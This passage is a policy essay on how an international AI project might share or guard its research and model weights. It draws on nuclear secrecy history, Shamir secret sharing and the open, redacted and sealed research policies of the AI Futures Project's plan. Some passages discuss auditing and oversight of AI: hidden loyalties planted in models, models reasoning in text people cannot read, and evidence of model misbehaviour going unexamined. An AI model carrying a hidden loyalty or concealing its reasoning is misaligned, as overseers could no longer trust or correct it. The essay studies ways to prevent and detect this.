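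This was a commercial loss that the United States could tolerate. A French communications satellite might take customers from Intelsat but would not endanger anyone. The rocket that launched the satellite was the technology with an obvious use in war, since a similar rocket could carry a nuclear warhead. A country could know how to build a satellite without being able to build the rocket.

A joint AI project could apply Intelsat's rule to results, such as a cheaper way to translate speech, that it could share with members without risking anything worse than lost customers. If it applied the rule to all its results, every member would receive the methods for training frontier AI, and only a shortage of chips would stop members from using those methods at home.

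### Giving members different levels of access

Hausenloy and colleagues would let as many countries as possible join MAGIC's ban on outside training but admit few people to its most advanced research. They want the project to choose its scientists by expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with as much international representation as possible. They think countries would still join without access to the research, because they would share the economic benefits and be safer. The ban works better with more members, and this arrangement lets more countries join without increasing the risk of leaks.

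The Fuchs case strained nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain, as History of Government notes. *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (1953) later set out a new US policy, with President Eisenhower's approval, on sharing atomic information with allies. Officials were to assume that the rate of leakage to the Soviet Union "would be very high" for any information they shared. The policy still gave allies more information than before, because they could not plan their defences without it.

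Officials therefore chose to share information whose loss the United States could tolerate. Allies could learn the effects of weapons of different sizes, roughly how many would support them in a war, and what Soviet forces could do, but not how to make the weapons or how many the United States had in total. According to a supporting paper, controls over materials and equipment were "more dependable than controls over information and ideas".

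Lay described finer distinctions between allies for ordinary military secrets. Britain and Canada could receive top-secret information, including research on new weapons. Other NATO countries could also receive top-secret information if the alliance needed it, but generally no research on a weapon until there was a working prototype. Australia and New Zealand could receive nothing classified above "secret". Despite these limits, Britain could pass some American research on guided missiles to Australia for a joint programme.

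A joint AI project could let every member use its models and receive warnings about dangers, but share its training methods with fewer of them. It should decide in advance which results it could tolerate being leaked. Members with less access may doubt what they are told, as the Soviet Union did when it received only the first stage of American atomic information. They might accept the limits more easily if scientists from their own countries worked on the restricted research, though those scientists might eventually take their knowledge home.

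### Keeping the founding group small

Forethought would limit the founders to nine countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualify because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because the world's chip industry depends on them. Forethought acknowledges that this leaves out most of the world's population, and lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of including countries besides the United States.

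If each member had a 3% yearly chance of a leak, nine founders would have a 24% chance of at least one leak a year, compared with 60% for thirty members. But a small group of friendly countries is not necessarily secure. Fuchs came to the American project through Britain, and Khan got German designs through the Netherlands. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands are all on Forethought's list. The four chip-industry countries are on it because of their bargaining power, which is no evidence of how well they vet scientists.

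The founders could require every member to meet a common security standard before seeing any research. In 1951, American law required any country receiving restricted atomic data to protect it adequately. Officials found they could judge this for a narrow exchange but would struggle to judge a country's security as a whole. A joint AI project would have the same difficulty, so it should probably approve particular laboratories and people instead of whole countries.

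### Dividing the weights

Forethought also proposes that, if feasible, the project should encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The main purpose is to stop the United States from taking over the project's data centres and keeping the finished model for itself.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, called threshold secret sharing. The project would lock the weights with a short digital key and then divide the key. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it:

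1. The project picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The key is the line's height at x = 0.
2. It tells Britain the height at x = 1, which is 10. It tells Japan the height at x = 2, which is 13, and Canada the height at x = 3, which is 16.
3. Britain and Japan put their numbers together. The line rises by 3 from x = 1 to x = 2, so it must have been at 7 when x was 0.

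On its own, Britain has only one point, and lines of every slope pass through it, so the key could be any number. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that one share provides no information about the key. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

This makes stealing the key very difficult. If each founder independently had a 3% chance of losing its share in a given year, the chance that thieves would collect six of the nine shares that year would be about 1 in 18 million. The risk is much higher if the founders have a weakness in common. If all nine stored their shares in the same kind of device and that device had a flaw, a thief might get every share at once. The founders should therefore use different equipment.

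The threshold also gives any four founders a veto, because the other five could not meet it. But six founders could unlock the weights without American consent, even though Forethought's voting rules let the United States block a release. The project could prevent this by requiring a second key that only the United States holds, though an American government could then shut everyone else out by refusing to use it.

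The division protects the weights best while nobody is using them. A data centre has to unlock them to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. A government that seized a data centre while the weights were unlocked might copy them. As a safeguard, Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. These would help only if somebody noticed the seizure in time, and one founder could also use its switch to threaten the others.

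Secret sharing protects ideas even less. The project could divide the file that describes the step-scoring technique among nine countries, but its scientists have to read the description to use the technique. Any one of them could then explain it to their own government, much as Fuchs explained the principle of the plutonium bomb. With that explanation and enough chips, the government could train a new model without unlocking the project's existing one.

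### Why wider access might reduce the danger

Countries left out of a joint project have more reason to build AI of their own. Forethought therefore wants countries that stop training frontier models, even those that do not join, to receive cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity. This is meant to make stealing the weights or racing against the project less attractive.

Sharing the project's models and profits could prevent more proliferation than it causes through leaks. As an invented example, suppose each of twenty excluded countries has a 4% chance per year of starting a covert project. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 56%. If sharing cut each country's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one covert project would fall to 18%. Adding a 0.2% yearly chance that each country leaks the training method would bring the chance of either event to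 only 21%.

Miller's study gives some support to the idea that dependence restrains governments, but it also suggests that governments determined to build a bomb in secret often did better without a nuclear power programme, because they attracted less attention. Israel and North Korea built reactors secretly, and Iraq worked on enrichment largely undetected in the 1980s. Sharing AI's benefits would probably discourage undecided governments from building their own AI, but a government convinced that it needed its own AI to survive might accept the benefits and keep building in secret.

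Wider access could also prevent the project from becoming a tool of one country. Forethought calls this one of the main reasons for an international project and argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would insist on checks against the others. A member that merely uses the models has little such protection, since the country controlling the project could cut it off during a dispute. A member that holds the weights and the training methods could carry on alone, but it could also misuse them or have them stolen.

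Members can have some protection without learning how to train frontier AI. For example, a share of the key lets Canada help block the release of the weights, and a kill switch lets it stop a data centre that another founder has seized.

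## Open research compared with sealed research

A joint project could publish almost all of its research and guard only the weights, so it would not have to decide which members see the research. A spy on the staff would then find little to steal, but a covert project could read the same papers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to agree to a slowdown, recommends roughly this policy and compares it with three stricter ones. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan's aims as slowing research, forcing AI laboratories to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

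Under the plan, companies go on building and selling AI while the two governments monitor their data centres and limit how fast their methods improve. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything, then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan is a treaty between rivals and involves many developers, but a joint project would have the same four policies to choose from.

### Four ways to run the research

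The open policy, which the plan calls "total research transparency", depends on two kinds of data centre. One runs approved models for customers and releases only the models' answers, and the other trains new models. Several companies' training centres would share a campus, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure each company kept full records.

The weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items would go into a database that no human could read, not even the company's researchers. Everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, would go into a second database. Anyone could request material from it, and whatever left the campus would also appear in a free public archive. To protect the weights, the campus would cap outgoing data, and people would bid for a share of the limited bandwidth. Members of the public could also buy computing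 time on the campus and experiment on half-trained models, as the company's researchers do.

Under the redacted policy, researchers work inside a guarded site alongside auditors from both countries. Finished weights go to the data centres that serve customers, and the auditors write reports that both governments must approve before release. The researchers also go home from time to time, which is how the group expects most leaks to happen.

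The sealed policy tries to prevent leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on the site, forbidding them to send messages out, and letting only the model's weights leave. Even a redacted report would be risky, since somebody could hide pieces of the weights in its wording. The governments would have to trust their auditors almost completely, because nobody outside would know enough to oversee the work.

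The last policy is to ban research that needs large amounts of computing power. Governments would declare their chips and inspectors would visit the data centres, but nobody would need to read a rival's code. In the plan's scenario, the world adopts this ban for about six months in 2029.

| Policy | What leaves the research site | Who checks the work | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
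| Open | Nearly everything, but weights go only to approved data centres | Both countries' auditors, rival companies and the public | About 67% |
| Redacted | Weights for approved data centres, approved reports, and staff | Both countries' auditors, with outsiders reading the reports | About 47% |
| Sealed | Weights for approved data centres | Auditors who stay on the site | About 14% |
| No large-scale research | Nothing, because there is no such site | Inspectors who look for chips and check their use | No new methods to leak |

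The group calls its percentages very rough. Its members are not security experts, and they would like security experts to make their own forecasts. The figure for open research is below 100% because some progress comes from better training data, some of which would stay secret. The estimates also don't account for when a method leaks, so a leak after a week counts the same as one after five years, although the later leak would help a covert project much less.

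### The case for openness

The plan's main argument concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Officials judging a safety case today would have to rely heavily on employees of the company they were regulating, since few other experts have seen the evidence. Sharing the evidence with rival companies would help, because they would gain from exposing a competitor's recklessness. But all the companies might prefer weak rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics and other independent experts could publish their own analyses, and officials could compare them.

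*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an evaluator at METR, describes how hard it is at present for outsiders to evaluate AI companies. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to write its questions in advance and show how each one related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a small team could discuss all the answers. When METR could talk to more of its peers, they raised many points the team had not considered.

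Openness would also let many more people work on alignment. The plan estimates that only a small fraction of qualified researchers can currently study the latest models and evidence. The others work at universities, non-profits or companies that are behind the leading developers.

Open research would also give companies less reason to race, because they would have to share any better method with their competitors. For example, many researchers think it is safer for models to reason in readable text, but each company has a reason to study reasoning that people cannot read, in case a competitor develops it first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was making a serious attempt, and it would gain little by making one itself. If only auditors could see the research, the company might hope to keep the advantage and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that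 the method was safe.

Openness would make it harder to give an AI system a hidden loyalty, such as a tendency to favour its maker or a government when it matters most. The public could follow the records of every training step and might notice a loyalty that auditors missed because they were busy, or ignored because they favoured the same party.

Several AI researchers welcomed this part of the plan, including some with doubts about the rest. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with some of the plan but loved its push for more transparency. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, thinks verification and very strong transparency would go "pretty far" even if governments carried out the rest badly.

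### Costs and objections

The plan accepts that its open policy would help covert projects. To limit that help, it relies mainly on slowing the invention of new methods, so that there are fewer to leak. It also acknowledges that companies might try to look safe by avoiding experiments likely to produce embarrassing results they could not hide, such as tests of how often a model misbehaves. That would weaken the argument about safety cases, because some of the most useful evidence would not exist for the public to see.

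The leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the policy. The METR evaluator calls it "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and give away much of America's lead over China. The evaluator expects a weaker policy based on outside audits. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests a milder change, with companies going back to publishing the science behind their models. OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed results in 2022 on how computing power, data and design affect a model's abilities.

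Other critics think openness would speed up the research it is meant to slow. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers giving ideas away, as Google did with the transformer. The commenter would restrict advanced knowledge to people with security clearances and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter objected that if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know about it, and they are the two parties best able to use it in secret.

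Competition might also continue under open research. A company that invents a method can use it before others have copied it, and publishing attracts researchers who want credit. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found the point about credit compelling and conceded on a podcast that the slowdown has to come from regulation "instead of just trusting the transparency to do enough". Companies could also use methods that work only with their own private data or hardware, so competitors would gain little from reading about them.

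Published methods could also improve models whose weights are already public. Many people have enough hardware to run and adapt the smaller ones. A new method that made them much more capable would be available to criminals as well as governments, and inspecting large data centres would not prevent its use.

Even when research is public, someone still has to decide whether to ban a dangerous method. In the plan's story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that threats and yelling are not a procedure for settling disputes. If bargaining fails, the plan's last resort is for each country to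 be able to destroy the other's AI chips. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to add, and that visible research would improve on today's situation even if governments handled each case as it arose.

A rule that requires publication can also fail in small ways. Another commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper too vague for anyone to repeat the work. An American agency with 200 staff notices, but it is also handling complaints about biased models and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time it makes progress, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. On the monitored campus, outsiders could look up the code instead of relying on the paper. They would still need an agency with the time and authority to act on what they found.

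### Working out the trade-off

The best policy depends on how much harm leaks would do and how much harm better scrutiny would prevent. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would rise by 10 percentage points if every new method reached covert projects, and that smaller leaks do proportionally less harm. Leaks would then add 6.7 points of risk under the open policy, 4.7 under the redacted one and 1.4 under the sealed one. Openness would be the best choice only if, leaks aside, it cut risk by over 2 points more than redaction and over 5.3 points more than sealing the site.

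Nobody has measured these benefits. As an invented example, suppose scrutiny under the open policy makes the world 8 points safer than it would be with a sealed site, and the redacted policy provides half that benefit. The table subtracts each policy's benefit from the harm done by leaks, so the lowest number is best.

| Harm if everything leaked | Open | Redacted | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −1.3 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
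| 30 points | +12.1 | +10.1 | +4.2 |

Openness is the best policy in the first row and the worst in the second. The sealed policy becomes better than openness when a full leak would add about 15 points.

The redacted policy is never the best choice in this example, however harmful a leak would be. Replacing a sealed site with a redacted one raises the leak from 14% to 47%, which is 62% of the way to the open policy's figure. Redaction is therefore worth choosing only if it also brings more than 62% of the benefit of openness. If it brought 6 of the 8 points, it would be the best policy whenever a full leak would add between 10 and about 18 points. A project would need unusually informative reports to justify redaction as a compromise.

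The harm from a leak depends largely on how much hardware a covert project has. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses an estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) before the deal began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both governments are competent. Its median is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds them later. The plan's story about a Chinese covert project gives it only about 500,000, out of roughly 200 million worldwide. If the median is right, the story probably understates how capable covert projects would be. The group says its members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

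The second row of the table could be closer to the truth than the first if inspectors missed 5% of the world's chips, or if someone found a way to train powerful AI with very little hardware. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that such leaps have rarely happened. That record is reassuring for a few years, but less so for a deal meant to last a decade in which AI systems do much of the research.

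Leaked methods could also do harm if the treaty collapsed, even without any covert project. The plan slows the improvement of methods but lets companies keep adding chips. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls those chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use them for dangerous research if the rules broke down. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the build-up of chips should be the main concern. If the build-up continued and methods were published, every company would have both the hardware and the latest methods when the treaty collapsed.

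The comparison depends on the leak estimates. If a sealed site leaked 50% of its methods instead of 14%, openness would have to be only 1.7 points better in other ways to beat it. One researcher who left early and remembered several methods might cause such a leak. If redaction leaked 20% instead of 47%, openness would have to be 4.7 points better in other ways to beat it, so the 4 points in the example would no longer be enough.

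The percentages are shares of whatever progress researchers make, and openness could change the total. If it discouraged companies and they made 30% less progress, a covert project would receive no more than under redaction, because 67% of 70 is about 47. If the critics are right and openness sped up progress by half, the covert project would receive as much as if everything had leaked at the normal pace. In the example, openness would then do worse than both other policies even when a full leak would add only 10 points. Regulators could prevent this speedup if they controlled the pace of research, as Dean thinks they must.

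Secrecy can give other countries an extra reason to steal a model. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China would have to steal Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to find out what it could do. Under the open policy, Chinese researchers could test such a model on the campus. They might still want the weights, but they would not need to steal them to learn what the model could do.

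Some of these uncertainties should shrink as inspectors learn how well they can find hidden chips. This is a reason to begin with the redacted policy and open up later, because a project cannot make a method secret again after publishing it. But the early choices about what to train and which risks to accept may matter most, and outside critics would see them only after they were made.

### Whether the plan suits a single project

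A sole sanctioned project would lose some of the benefits the plan expects from openness. The METR evaluator thinks researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to criticise one another, but a sole legal developer would have no competitors. University researchers could read the project's code, but after a ten-year ban few of them would have trained a large model. Selling computing time inside the project's data centre would help preserve those skills. The project could also pay a second team to challenge the first, though both teams would have the same employer.

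Openness would do little to reduce racing, because the ban would already have removed the project's lawful rivals. It also would not spread power as intended, because other companies could read the methods but could not legally use them to train a frontier model.

Other benefits of openness would grow, since a hidden loyalty would be more dangerous if everybody depended on one developer's models. Suppose 3 of the 8 points in the earlier example came from less racing. A single project would get only the other 5, just short of the 5.3 required for openness to be better than a sealed site. If the lack of competitors made public scrutiny worth 2 points more, the total would rise to 7 and openness would again be the better choice. The case for openness at a single project therefore depends mainly on how well the public could judge its work without help from rival developers.

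Plans for a national project have tended to start from the danger of spies. Much of *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is about counterintelligence and securing data centres and staff. That makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China. A project that several countries own also has to convince its members that nobody is misusing it, which is harder if they cannot see the research.

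A joint project run by a group of allies would also lack the auditors from two rival governments that the plan calls for, unless it invited monitors from outside the group. Even if the United States and China owned the project together, both might overlook a danger in a model they expected to profit from.

A commercial consortium would have many competitors to examine its work, but it could not sensibly adopt the open policy alone, because those competitors would still keep their own discoveries secret. The policy reduces racing only if it covers every frontier developer, so the consortium's member states would have to impose it on private companies and persuade other countries to do the same.

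A shared research laboratory could be one of the outside critics. Under the plan's rules, it could buy computing time on the companies' campuses, repeat the experiments behind their safety cases and publish what it found. It would need far less money than a developer and would have no frontier model of its own to protect.
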